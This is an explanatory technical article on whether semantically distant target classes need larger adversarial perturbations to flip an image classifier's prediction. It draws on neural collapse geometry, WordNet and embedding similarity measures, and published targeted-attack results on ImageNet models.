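# How semantic distance between classes affects the perturbation needed to change an image classifier's prediction

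## What is being measured

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the thousand categories of ImageNet, the photo collection researchers most often use to train and test classifiers. A small, well-chosen change to the picture can switch the prediction. In *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) used seven algorithms to search for such changes to one photograph, which the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled "mixing bowl". One algorithm switched the label to "eggnog", a drink whose photographs nearly always include a bowl-like vessel. Others switched it to "wool" and "viaduct", which look nothing like a bowl.

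Standard scoring counts each of these as one success because the label changed. It doesn't show whether a switch needs a larger change when the new class is further in meaning from the old one (dog to lobster rather than dog to wolf), or at which layer of a network the switch is easiest. The mixing bowl example doesn't answer either question, because the algorithms worked under different limits on the size of the change. Answering them requires a measure of the change and a measure of the distance between classes, and neither is straightforward.

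The source class is the one the classifier predicts before the perturbation. The target class is the one the experimenter wants it to predict afterwards. Untargeted searches accept any wrong class.

### From image to prediction, and from noise to image

An image enters a classifier as a long list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. The first layer computes weighted sums of those numbers, passes them through a simple nonlinear function and hands the resulting list to the next layer, which does the same. The numbers that a layer outputs for one image are its activations. The last list before the class scores, *h*, comes from the penultimate layer. From it the network computes one raw score per class, the logit:

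logit of class *c* = *w*<sub>c</sub> · *h* + *b*<sub>c</sub>

Here *w*<sub>c</sub> is a list of weights the network has learned for class *c*, and *b*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. The network predicts the class with the highest logit. An image lies on a decision boundary when two classes tie for the highest logit. A targeted switch therefore has to raise the target's logit above all the others. Exceeding the source class's logit is not enough, since a third class may have a higher logit than both.

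A generator works in the opposite direction from a classifier, turning numbers into an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), it learns to do this while a second network learns to tell its images from real ones. Once trained, the generator passes a list of random numbers through its layers, each of which produces activations, and outputs an image. Early layers tend to hold information about objects and later ones about materials, edges and colours, according to *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (Dunn, Hanu and colleagues, 2020).

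A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. In the standard account, given in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026), training mixes random noise into real images in known proportions, and the network learns to estimate the clean image. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each of many steps. An extra term called guidance can push every step towards a chosen class. For both kinds of generator, the latent space is the space of inputs or hidden activations from which the model produces the image.

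### Where the change goes in

The most direct way to change a classifier's prediction is to add a perturbation δ to the pixels of an image *x*, so that the classifier receives *x* + δ. The search for δ usually follows the gradient of the target class's logit, which shows how to change each pixel to raise that logit fastest. The perturbed image often looks unchanged to a person. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers perturb training images to fool the classifier, then train it on those images with the correct labels. This makes the classifier less sensitive to small pixel changes.

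Perturbations can also change the generator's activations. Dunn and colleagues add a perturbation to the activations at each layer and pass the sum to the next layer. This changes the pixels indirectly, so the change tends to take forms the generator has learned to produce, such as a different outline or texture.

The third place to add a perturbation is inside the classifier. The experimenter feeds in an unaltered image, adds a perturbation to the activations at some layer, and lets the later layers run as usual. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a similar procedure for models that answer questions about pictures. The procedure subtracts the part of the activations along a direction for object A, adds activation along a direction for object B, and then checks whether the model reports B even though the picture still shows A.

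Activation changes come in two forms. A search can look for a separate perturbation for every image, as with pixels. Steering instead adds a direction fixed in advance, with a chosen strength. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) calls the difference of two means the most widely used way to get that direction. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) writes it out for language models, and it carries over to images directly. Take a layer, average its activations over many images of the source class, average them over many images of the target class, and subtract:

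*v* = (mean of target class) − (mean of source class)

new activation = old activation + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. *Deep Feature Interpolation for Image Content Changes* (2016) used the same idea before the current work on language models. It moved a photograph's features along the same kind of difference and then turned them back into pixels. Its justification was that the two sets of images differed in only one attribute, so everything else would roughly cancel in the subtraction. Two ImageNet classes differ in much more than one attribute. Lobsters are often photographed on plates or sea floors, and dogs on lawns or sofas, so *v* also includes those surroundings.

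Wang and colleagues instead train a predictor to separate the target class from everything else and take the steering direction from that predictor. *MidSteer* (2026) describes a "concept switch" that reflects the activation across the plane perpendicular to the steering direction. The size of that change depends on how much of the concept the activation already held, so the experimenter does not set a strength.

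The perturbation magnitude is the Euclidean length of what the experimenter adds. It equals |α| times the length of *v*, so the same strength α can produce changes of different sizes. If the means of dog and lobster lie twice as far apart as those of dog and wolf, then α = 1 produces twice as large a change for dog and lobster. Reporting only α hides this difference, unless the experimenter first scales every *v* to the same length.

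### How far apart two classes are

WordNet, a database of English words, arranges nouns in a hierarchy that runs from "entity" at the top down to very specific terms. Wu-Palmer similarity compares how deep two classes sit in it with how deep their lowest common ancestor sits:

similarity = 2 × depth of lowest common ancestor / (depth of *a* + depth of *b*)

*Semantic Depth Matters* (Filus, Romaszewski and Żarski, 2025) lists the paths for a few classes. "Golden retriever" is at depth 18 and "garbage truck" is at depth 12. The last node their paths share is "whole", at depth 4, so their similarity is 2 × 4 / (18 + 12) = 0.27. The last node that "golden retriever" shares with "Labrador retriever" is "retriever", at depth 17, so their similarity is 2 × 17 / (18 + 18) = 0.94. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance.

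The similarity score also depends on how finely WordNet divides each category. In the same list, "coral reef" is at depth 8, and its most specific shared ancestor with "garbage truck" is "object", at depth 3. Its similarity to the truck is 6/20 = 0.30, slightly higher than the retriever's, although the retriever shares a more specific ancestor with the truck. The retriever scores lower because WordNet divides dogs more finely than reefs, which places it deeper in the hierarchy. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, add that many distant pairs receive the same value, so picking "the most distant class" often means breaking a tie arbitrarily. Researchers must also match each label to the right WordNet node. They found that the default match for "plate", meaning a dish, was baseball's home plate.

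Text embeddings avoid the hierarchy. A language model turns the name of a class into a vector *u*, its embedding, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two such vectors:

similarity = (*u*<sub>a</sub> · *u*<sub>b</sub>) / (‖*u*<sub>a</sub>‖ ‖*u*<sub>b</sub>‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Filus and Cruz-Duarte took embeddings from BERT and TinyLLAMA, which learned from text, and from CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions. For every class, they picked the most and the least similar other class as targets. Ties are rare because the scores are continuous, but the scores also depend on what the model learned in training, which for CLIP includes what things look like.

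The last measure, model-perceived similarity, is computed from the classifier without using the meanings of the class names. It is usually the cosine between the weight vectors *w*<sub>a</sub> and *w*<sub>b</sub> of two classes. Mopuri and colleagues treat each weight vector as a template, with the logit rising as the penultimate activations align more closely with it. Filus and colleagues also compute a version from errors, by counting how often the classifier labels images of one class as the other and averaging the two directions. Because the weights that define the cosine similarity also determine the prediction, a link between this similarity and the perturbation needed to change the prediction is partly a result of how the classifier works. Such a link is therefore weaker evidence about meaning than a link with WordNet would be.

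Raw values from different measures are not comparable. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, Mopuri and colleagues found that 95% of class pairs have a weight similarity below 0.1, while half of all pairs have a Wu-Palmer similarity above 0.4. Comparing ranks is safer, but the ranks often disagree too. An orchid and a sunflower are both flowers but look quite different. Deer and forest are far apart in WordNet, yet photographs of deer tend to include a forest. Both examples come from *Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018), which compares five WordNet measures with five visual ones on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. The rank correlation between the WordNet average and the visual average was 0.23, where 1 would mean identical order. WordNet similarity correlated somewhat better with the confusions of trained classifiers, at 0.39.

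Classes that look alike to a classifier can be far apart in meaning. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) reports that a soccer ball and a football helmet are close for the network but distant in WordNet. In Filus and colleagues' work, one network placed coral reefs near boletes, which are mushrooms that grow in clumps. Mopuri and colleagues saw a prediction switch between brain coral and jackfruit, which are both bumpy and round but have a Wu-Palmer similarity of 0.46. In their mixing bowl example, eggnog is the closer class by appearance, but a taxonomy could well put the viaduct nearer, because a bowl and a viaduct are both man-made objects and eggnog is a drink.

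The choice of distance measure can change the result. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) pasted objects onto backgrounds from other classes. Accuracy fell steadily with semantic distance when they derived distance from classifier weights, but fell and then rose when they used WordNet. This evidence is relevant but indirect, because they did not search for the perturbation needed to change a prediction.

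### Size, success and effort

The minimum perturbation is the smallest change that produces the target class. For pixels, it is the δ with the least length ‖δ‖ for which the classifier assigns *x* + δ to the target. No formula gives this δ for a deep network, so researchers search for it. A search can only show that a change of a certain size works, so every reported minimum is an upper bound on the true one, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis et al., 2026) points out. If a search works less well for semantically distant targets, it will overestimate their minimums by more, and semantic distance will seem to matter more than it does.

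Many studies fix a perturbation budget instead. *AttackBench* (2024) contrasts the two designs. A minimum-norm search looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, whereas a fixed-budget search caps the size of the change and shifts the prediction as far as it can within that cap. Fixed-budget studies report a success rate, which is the share of images classified as the target class. The fooling rate counts any change of label, so an attack that misses nearly all its distant targets can still have a high fooling rate if the images are assigned to other wrong classes.

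A success rate near 100% gives little information about the size of the perturbation needed. Suppose that every dog image needs a change of length 0.5 to become "wolf" and 1.5 to become "lobster". Both targets have a success rate of 100% with a budget of 3 and 0% with a budget of 0.2. Only a budget between the two lengths reveals the difference. With a budget of 1, for example, the success rate is 100% for wolf and 0% for lobster. A similar effect may explain one result of Filus and Cruz-Duarte, in which projected gradient descent, a strong fixed-budget attack that takes many small steps, reached close to 100% of both the most similar and the least similar targets.

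Reporting the whole curve of success rate against perturbation budget solves the problem. Scionis and colleagues argue for such curves because the curves of two classifiers can cross, which makes their ranking depend on the budget. The curves for two target classes could cross too. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) points out that minimum-norm results are enough to draw the curve, because the perturbation sizes found for each image determine the success rate at any budget.

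The effort needed to find a perturbation is a separate outcome from the perturbation's size. Researchers count effort in queries, which for Scionis and colleagues are forward passes through the network to compute logits and backward passes to compute gradients. A semantically distant target class might take many queries to reach and still need only a tiny change to the image. Query counts therefore measure how difficult the search is and cannot be used as a measure of perturbation magnitude.

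### Why equal lengths at two layers are not equal changes

Perturbation lengths at different layers can't be compared directly to find where a prediction is easiest to switch, partly because the layers differ in dimension. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, while the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a common classifier, has 2,048. Adding 0.01 to every number gives a perturbation of length 3.9 in the image but 0.45 in the layer.

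Activations also differ in scale. Dunn and colleagues give the example of one neuron with outputs from −1 to 1 and another with outputs from −0.1 to 0.1. A change of 0.5 is ordinary for the first but far outside the range of the second. They correct for this by multiplying each neuron's perturbation by the standard deviation of that neuron's activations, so the length they report is measured in standard deviations.

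That correction does not account for how a perturbation affects the image. In a generator, a change at an early layer may alter the shape of a building, while a change at a late layer may alter the texture of a brick. Dunn and colleagues therefore compare classifiers at the same group of generator layers and advise against comparing perturbation magnitudes between groups.

Perturbation lengths at different layers are not directly comparable, but this matters less when studying the effect of semantic distance than when comparing layers. At any one layer, an experimenter can divide the length needed to reach a distant target class by the length needed to reach a close one. The units cancel, so the ratio can be compared between early and late layers. Comparing how easy it is to change the prediction at layer 3 and at layer 10 in absolute terms requires a common measure, such as the resulting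 change in pixels or the typical distance between images at each layer.

### Fooling the classifier or changing the picture

A classifier's prediction can change while the image still shows the source class, or because the image now shows something else. Dunn and colleagues made a classifier label a generated image of a volcano "goldfish" by darkening the sky, adding erupting lava and placing a rocky outcrop in the foreground, though the image still showed a volcano. To check that images still showed their original class, they had five people vote on each one before and after the change, and counted a changed prediction as a classifier failure only if a majority still recognised that class.

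If the edit had produced an actual goldfish, the new prediction would have been correct, and the magnitude would have measured the distance between two images. In many cases that distance should grow with semantic distance, because a convincing image of a lobster has less in common with one of a dog than an image of a wolf does. Adding a perturbation to the classifier's own activations does not change the image, although it may produce activations that no real image would. For changes that only fool the classifier, the size needed depends on how the network arranges its classes relative to one another, which is easiest to describe at the last layer.

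## The geometry of class boundaries at the last layer

At the last layer, the shortest perturbation that brings two classes level has an exact formula, because each logit is a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. Take an image that the classifier assigns to the source class *s*, and let *h* be its penultimate activations. The source class leads the target class *t* by

gap = (*w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>) · *h* + *b*<sub>s</sub> − *b*<sub>t</sub>

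Adding a perturbation δ to *h* changes the gap by (*w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>) · δ. Among all perturbations of a given length, the one that closes the gap fastest points directly against *w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>. Each unit of its length removes ‖*w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>‖ from the gap, so the two classes tie after a perturbation of length

distance = ((*w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>) · *h* + *b*<sub>s</sub> − *b*<sub>t</sub>) / ‖*w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub>‖

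The boundary between two classes is flat at this layer, and the formula gives the perpendicular distance from *h* to it.

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) applied this calculation to deep networks. The algorithm works on pixels, where the boundaries are curved, so it treats the network as linear near the current image, using the gradients of the logits in place of the weights. It computes the distance to every other class's boundary, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes, in one illustration from whale to turtle. For GoogLeNet on ImageNet, the perturbations averaged 0.19% of the image's length, compared with 4.7% for an older method that takes a single gradient step.

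DeepFool always moves an image toward the nearest class boundary, so an experimenter can't choose the target class, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes. Its results therefore measure how close the nearest wrong class is, without comparing, for example, the distance from dog to wolf with the distance from dog to lobster.

### Why similar classes are not automatically closer

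Two classes that the network treats as similar have similar weight vectors. A photograph of a dog therefore produces a fairly high logit for "wolf", so the gap between the dog and wolf logits is small. But the similarity also makes *w*<sub>s</sub> − *w*<sub>t</sub> short, so each unit of perturbation closes less of the gap. If the gap is 4 for wolf and 10 for lobster, and the weight differences have lengths 0.8 and 2, both boundaries are at a distance of 5.

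A simplified case shows which effect usually wins. Measure all activations from the average of the class means, so that each class has a centred mean *m*. Assume that the biases are equal in these coordinates, that each weight vector is proportional to its class's centred mean, and that all the centred means have the same length *r*. Let *c* be the cosine between *m*<sub>s</sub> and *m*<sub>t</sub>. For an image that lies exactly on the source class's mean, the gap is proportional to *r*²(1 − *c*) and the length of the weight difference is proportional to *r*√(2(1 − *c*)), with the same constant in both. Dividing one by the other gives

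distance = *r*√((1 − *c*)/2)

The distance to the boundary is half the straight-line distance between the two class means. As *c* rises, the logit gap shrinks faster than the weight difference, so the boundary is closer when the classes are similar. It is 0.45*r* away with *c* = 0.6 and 0.71*r* away with *c* = 0, so the unrelated target class needs a perturbation 58% longer.

The result depends on the assumptions. Suppose the target class is unrelated to the source class (*c* = 0), but its centred mean and weight vector are twice as long. The gap is unchanged, but the weight difference is now √5 times as long as the source class's weight vector, so the boundary is at a distance of *r*/√5, or 0.45*r*. This is the same distance as for the similar class in the example above. Differences in length between classes can therefore hide an effect of similarity or be mistaken for one.

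Real images also scatter around their class mean. A photograph of a husky may lie much closer to the wolf mean than the average husky does, which shortens its distance to the boundary between the two classes without changing the distance between their means.

### Neural collapse

Late in training, *c* tends towards the same value for every pair of classes. Developers often continue training after the network classifies all its training images correctly, because the loss, the quantity that training reduces, can still fall. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) studied this late phase in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks from three families of architecture on seven image datasets, including ImageNet.

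In these networks, the penultimate activations of training images moved closer to their class means. The centred means approached equal lengths and equal pairwise angles, with the angles as wide as possible. The weight vectors aligned with the centred means, and the network increasingly predicted the class whose mean was nearest to *h*. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse. The assumptions of the simplified case come from neural collapse: equal lengths, weights proportional to centred means, and images that lie on their class mean.

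In the ideal form, three class means make an equilateral triangle and four make a regular tetrahedron. The cosine for *K* classes follows from the centring. The centred means add up to zero, and the squared length of their sum is *Kr*² + *K*(*K* − 1)*cr*², so

*c* = −1/(*K* − 1)

With ten classes, *c* is −0.11 and every boundary is 0.75*r* from the source class's mean. With ImageNet's thousand classes, *c* is −0.001 and every boundary is 0.71*r* away. A feature vector at the dog class's mean would need a perturbation of the same size to be classified as a wolf, a lobster or a viaduct, so semantic distance would not matter at this layer. Papyan and colleagues similarly conclude that no two classes should be easier to confuse than any other two.

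One reason to expect this symmetry is that the usual training loss depends only on the probability the network assigns to the correct class. For a photo of a dog, the loss is the same whether the network gives the remaining probability to "wolf" or to "lobster". Papyan and colleagues also proved that equal spacing minimizes the error rate in a simple model where a small amount of random noise surrounds each class mean and the means can't exceed a fixed length.

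In DeepFool tests on 100 images from the test set for each network and dataset, the perturbation needed to change the label grew during the late phase of training. The geometry may explain this growth. A class with one close neighbour at *c* = 0.6 has its nearest boundary at 0.45*r*, and spreading the means evenly moves that boundary out to at least 0.71*r*. But DeepFool accepts any new label, so the measurement does not show whether near and distant target classes had become equally hard to reach.

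### How much class structure survives

Trained networks approach the ideal arrangement but don't reach it, and an average over all pairs of classes can hide the few pairs that matter. Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026), in *Topological Neural Collapse*, trained fully connected networks on four image datasets and measured how far the geometry of the class means was from the ideal, where 0 is a perfect match. The values were between 0.70 and 1.27 before training and between 0.19 and 0.27 at the end. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the final value was 0.19.

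The effect of a departure of 0.19 depends on how it is distributed across pairs of classes. If the class means have equal lengths and the departure is spread over all 45 pairs, a typical cosine differs from the ideal value of −0.11 by about 0.07, which changes the distance to the boundary by roughly 3%. If the departure comes mainly from one pair, such as cat and dog, that pair could have a cosine near 0.3, which would make its boundary about a fifth closer than the others. A network can therefore score well on an overall measure of collapse and still have a few pairs of classes that are much easier to switch between.

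An experimenter can check individual pairs before perturbing anything, because computing the cosine between two class-weight vectors requires no images. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) uses the spread of these cosines as a practical measure of collapse. Mopuri and colleagues' finding that 95% of GoogLeNet's class pairs have a weight similarity below 0.1 can be read in the same way. On average, about 50 of a class's 999 possible targets are above that value. In the simplified case, a cosine below 0.1 puts the boundary at least 0.67*r* away. Unless many cosines are strongly negative, semantic distance would then separate a small group of close relatives from all other classes, but would hardly distinguish a lobster from a viaduct as a target for a dog image.

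#### Evidence from changed labels

If the remaining structure follows meaning, it should appear when the labels and the contents of the images disagree. In one experiment from *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) created this disagreement by randomly splitting each CIFAR-10 class into two labels, making 20 in all. The two halves of "dog" contain the same kind of picture, but complete collapse would place them as far apart as dogs and trucks. At the end of training, the halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other labels, although the pattern had weakened.

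This experiment comes close to addressing semantic distance because each half has its own weights and decision boundary. But it covers only the extreme case of two labels with identical meaning, and Yang and colleagues measured distances between activations and did not look for perturbations.

They also did the reverse, merging the ten classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplane with dog and cat with ship. A ResNet-18 trained on the five labels formed five clusters, as neural collapse predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. To test how much information remained, the researchers used an algorithm to find two groups within each cluster, then trained a linear classifier on those groups. The classifier reached 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same as a network trained on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after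 1,000 passes through the training data. They appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, an older architecture.

The similarity of the merged classes also affected how much they overlapped in the last layer. When Yang and colleagues trained on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, crabs and lobsters overlapped within the superclass of non-insect invertebrates, while the other three members stood apart. Bicycles and motorcycles also overlapped, but buses, pickup trucks and trains were separate from them. When classes were grouped at random instead, the members of each superclass were much more distinct. Classes that share a label have no boundary between them, so these results bear only indirectly on perturbation size. They do show that the last layer can reflect degrees of similarity that the labels don't contain.

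#### Evidence from the ImageNet hierarchy

In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) tracked the relations between ImageNet classes throughout training. A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is for "bulldog". They sorted the thousand classes into 522 artefacts, 398 animals and 80 others, and counted how often a network's predicted class fell into the right group. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on these groups after 6 passes through the data, compared with 64 passes for random groups of the same sizes.

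They also compared the distance between classes in WordNet with how much the classes' activations overlapped, and found a correlation that rose quickly over the first five passes through the training data, peaked at 0.6 in the upper layers midway through training, and then declined. The decline is consistent with neural collapse, in which training gradually removes the relations between classes. But a correlation measures how well two orderings agree, so a weak one could accompany a large difference in boundary distance for a few pairs of classes.

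The final accuracies in the same study show that the hierarchy still shapes errors at the end of training. ResNet-50 put 79% of validation images in the right class and 97.7% in the right group, compared with 87.6% for random groups. Only about one in nine misclassified images therefore ended up in the wrong real group, compared with roughly six in ten for random groups. Complete collapse would produce no such preference, but the network never trained on these images. *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) confirms earlier findings that collapse on the training images does not carry over to test images. Even if the class means were equally spaced, a new photograph of a dog could lie off its class mean and nearer to "wolf" than to "lobster", and experiments that perturb test images start from such points.

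The boundary formula uses the similarity between classes in the model's representations, so semantic distance matters only to the extent that it matches this similarity. The two partly match. *A Visual Embedding for the Unsupervised Extraction of Abstract Semantics* (2015) built a vector for each ImageNet class from a network's activations and found that the similarities between these vectors correlated with the similarities between the classes in WordNet.

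#### Training time and layer width

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why some networks keep class structure and others lose it. They trained small language models on artificial languages whose structure they knew exactly. In the simplest language, each of eight labels combined a colour with a shape. "Red circle" and "red square" shared a colour, but the labels did not encode this.

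After 30 passes through the 800 examples, the models' last layer reflected the shared colours and shapes. By 10,000 passes this pattern had weakened and the representations had moved towards equal spacing, though earlier layers could keep more of the pattern. The paper suggests that the class relations other researchers saw in image classifiers are also an early phase. That would fit the decline on ImageNet, but the smaller clusters that Yang and colleagues found after 1,000 passes show that the phase can outlast an ordinary training run.

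In the most complex of the three languages, which had 16 labels in the main comparison, models with 8 or 16 numbers in each layer kept more of the semantic pattern than wider models did. Lack of room may be part of the reason, since a layer with *d* numbers can hold at most *d* + 1 equally spaced class means, so a layer of 8 can't space 16 classes equally.

The same limit applies to some common image classifiers. ResNet-50 has 2,048 penultimate activations, more than enough for ImageNet's thousand classes, but ResNet-18 has only 512, which is too few. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied networks with far more classes than dimensions. They found that training maximises the smallest margin between any one class and all the rest. *CÆNL* (2026) cites new theory for the range from *d* + 2 to 2*d* classes, where other arrangements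 replace the equal spacing. For ResNet-18 this range is 514 to 1,024, which includes ImageNet's thousand. Some target classes must then be closer than others. Because the labels treat all classes alike, they can't determine which pairs are closer, but the content of the images could.

### When a third class gets in the way

The boundary formula involves only the source and target classes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe a class's region in a linear classifier as a solid with flat faces, each forming the boundary with one competing class. Switching the prediction to a chosen target class requires putting *h* on the correct side of every face of the target's region, which on ImageNet means meeting 999 conditions, one for each other class.

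In this example, the source class *s* is "sports car", the target class *t* is "moving van" and a third class *k* is "pickup". The centred means of *s* and *t* have cosine 0, and the centred mean of *k* has cosine 0.6 with both. Under the assumptions of the simplified case, *h* moves in a straight line from the mean of *s* towards the mean of *t*. This is steering with the difference of the two means, and the strength α is the fraction of the distance covered. The logits change as follows, scaled so that the logit of *s* starts at 1.

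| α | Distance covered | Logit of *s* | Logit of *t* | Logit of *k* | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | *s* |
| 0.4 | 0.57*r* | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | tie between *s* and *k* |
| 0.5 | 0.71*r* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | *k* |
| 0.6 | 0.85*r* | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | tie between *t* and *k* |

The formula places the boundary at the midpoint, but the classifier predicts "pickup" there. The push must be 0.85*r* long, 20% longer than the formula gives, for "moving van" to score as high as "pickup".

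A shorter route exists. It moves towards *t* and away from both *s* and *k*:

δ = ⅔*m*<sub>t</sub> − ⅓*m*<sub>s</sub> − ⅓*m*<sub>k</sub>

At the end of this route all three logits equal 0.47, and any small step towards *t* and away from the other two gives the target class the highest logit. The length of δ is 0.73*r*, 3% more than the two-class distance, so most of the extra length in the straight push comes from the choice of direction. A search that accounts for every competing class would find the shorter route, but steering with the difference of two means would not.

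A third class with the same cosine to both *s* and *t* has the highest logit at the midpoint when that cosine exceeds (1 + *c*)/2. This threshold is 0.5 for an unrelated pair with *c* = 0 and 0.8 for a similar pair with *c* = 0.6. In a family of dog breeds that all have cosine 0.6 with one another, no third breed would have the highest logit at the midpoint between two others. A class between two unrelated classes can more easily exceed the threshold, so steering in a straight line from *s* to *t* can exaggerate the effect of semantic distance. Complete neural collapse would remove this problem, because every other class's logit would stay below zero along the whole path.

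### From the last layer back to the pixels

All these distances concern changes to the penultimate activations. A change to the pixels or to an earlier layer reaches *h* only through the layers in between, which are nonlinear and can stretch some directions much more than others. For a small pixel change, the distance to the boundary is approximately

pixel distance ≈ gap / ‖gradient of the gap with respect to the pixels‖

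The gradient depends on the weight difference and on how strongly the earlier layers amplify changes in that direction. Suppose the wolf and lobster boundaries are both 7 units from *h*. If a pixel change of length 1 can move *h* by 20 units towards the wolf boundary but only 10 towards the lobster boundary, the pixel distance is 0.35 to wolf and 0.7 to lobster. With different amplification, the lobster boundary could be the closer one in pixel space.

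Su and colleagues found that networks can amplify targeted perturbations much more than random noise. They trained two types of network on CIFAR-10 until the last layer collapsed, then changed each pixel of the training images by at most 8/255 of the brightness range. Random noise of comparable size barely disturbed the arrangement of the activations. Targeted perturbations always changed the prediction to the chosen class, and moved the penultimate activations from the direction of one class mean to nearly the direction of another. Each source class had only one target, the next class on the list, so the experiment does not compare near and distant targets.

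The same kind of perturbation barely changed the representations in early layers. Su and colleagues classified perturbed images by the nearest class mean at an early layer and got about 40% right, while the full network got none right. The perturbation starts small and grows through the network, as does the separation between classes.

Su and colleagues found that adversarially trained classifiers collapse to the same equally spaced arrangement, for both clean and perturbed training images. These networks classified all the perturbed training images correctly, while the ordinary networks failed on them. The two kinds of classifier have nearly the same geometry at the last layer but need very different pixel changes to switch a prediction. Equal spacing at the last layer therefore can't establish that near and distant target classes are equally hard to reach by changing pixels.

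## Pixel experiments that vary the target class

The most direct way to test whether a distant target class needs a larger pixel change is to attack the same image toward a close target and toward a distant one, then compare the results. Filus and Cruz-Duarte did this with the ImageNet classifiers EfficientNetV2-B0, MobileNetV2 and ResNet50V2. They used WordNet, BERT, TinyLLAMA and CLIP separately to choose the closest and most distant targets for each source class. They ran five attack methods on photographs from a 2017 competition and counted how often each method reached its target.

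The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack reached close targets far more often than distant ones. With targets chosen using CLIP, it changed EfficientNetV2-B0's prediction to the closest class for 28% of images and to the most distant class for 1%. The rates were 47% and 9% on MobileNetV2, and 26% and 1% on ResNet50V2. Projected gradient descent (PGD) succeeded at least 99% of the time for both close and distant targets on all three classifiers.

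Filus and Cruz-Duarte do not report the size of their perturbations or the limits they set on them, so their experiment tests whether distant targets are harder to reach, but not how much larger a perturbation those targets need. The paper's printed formula for the targeted success rate has the opposite sign and would count failures, but its tables give the share of images that reached the target.

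### Why a strong search hides the difference

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss for the target class, a quantity that falls as the target becomes more probable. It then changes every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, whichever lowers the loss:

perturbed image = *x* − ε × sign(gradient)

The gradient describes the classifier only near the starting image, so a step long enough to leave the source class often ends in a class that the experimenter didn't choose. With targets chosen using CLIP, FGSM changed 88% of EfficientNetV2-B0's labels whether the target was the closest or the most distant class. The new label matched the target in 27% of images for the closest class and 1% for the most distant.

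Some of those failed attacks may have landed on a class similar to the target. Mopuri and colleagues propose also counting such attacks as successful, for example when the target was "lobster" and the classifier predicted "crab". That score would separate them from attacks that landed on an unrelated class.

A longer FGSM step can undo a successful attack. In an example from *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019), a classifier labelled a photograph of a frog "deer" at ε = 0.1 but "frog" again at ε = 0.2. The smallest ε that works with FGSM can therefore be a poor estimate of the minimum perturbation.

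PGD takes many small steps of the same kind. After each one, it computes a new gradient and trims any pixel change that exceeds the limit. The new gradients let it follow a curved route and turn away from a third class that gets the highest logit along the way. With a large limit, it can reach both close and distant targets.

C&W has no fixed limit on size. It looks for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

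‖δ‖² + max(highest other logit − target's logit, −κ)

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second falls as the target's logit rises, until that logit exceeds every other by κ. With κ = 0 the search settles close to the decision boundary, so C&W is often used to estimate minimum perturbations. Given enough steps, C&W can usually reach any target. *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (Burkard and Lagesse, 2019) reports a 100% success rate with C&W on images of handwritten digits. The low rates on ImageNet are therefore probably due to searches that stopped early. If so, the 28% and 1% reflect the effort needed to find a perturbation at least as much as the size of the perturbation.

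Filus and Cruz-Duarte's other two methods are variants of these. The momentum iterative method (MIM) works like PGD but carries over part of each earlier gradient into the next step. SPSA estimates the classifier's gradients from its outputs for randomly altered copies of the image, instead of computing them directly.

The five methods fall into two groups. The table gives the average targeted success rate over the three classifiers.

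| Measure used to choose targets | C&W, FGSM, SPSA: closest | C&W, FGSM, SPSA: most distant | MIM, PGD: closest | MIM, PGD: most distant | All five: closest | All five: most distant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 26% | 1% | 99% | 96% | 55% | 39% |
| WordNet | 27% | 7% | 99% | 99% | 56% | 44% |
| BERT | 14% | 3% | 98% | 98% | 48% | 41% |
| TinyLLAMA | 11% | 2% | 98% | 96% | 46% | 40% |

Averaged over all five methods, the success rate with CLIP's targets is only 1.4 times as high for the closest class as for the most distant one. For the three weaker methods alone, the ratio is about 18. The five-method ratio is smaller because MIM and PGD have nearly the same high success rate for both classes.

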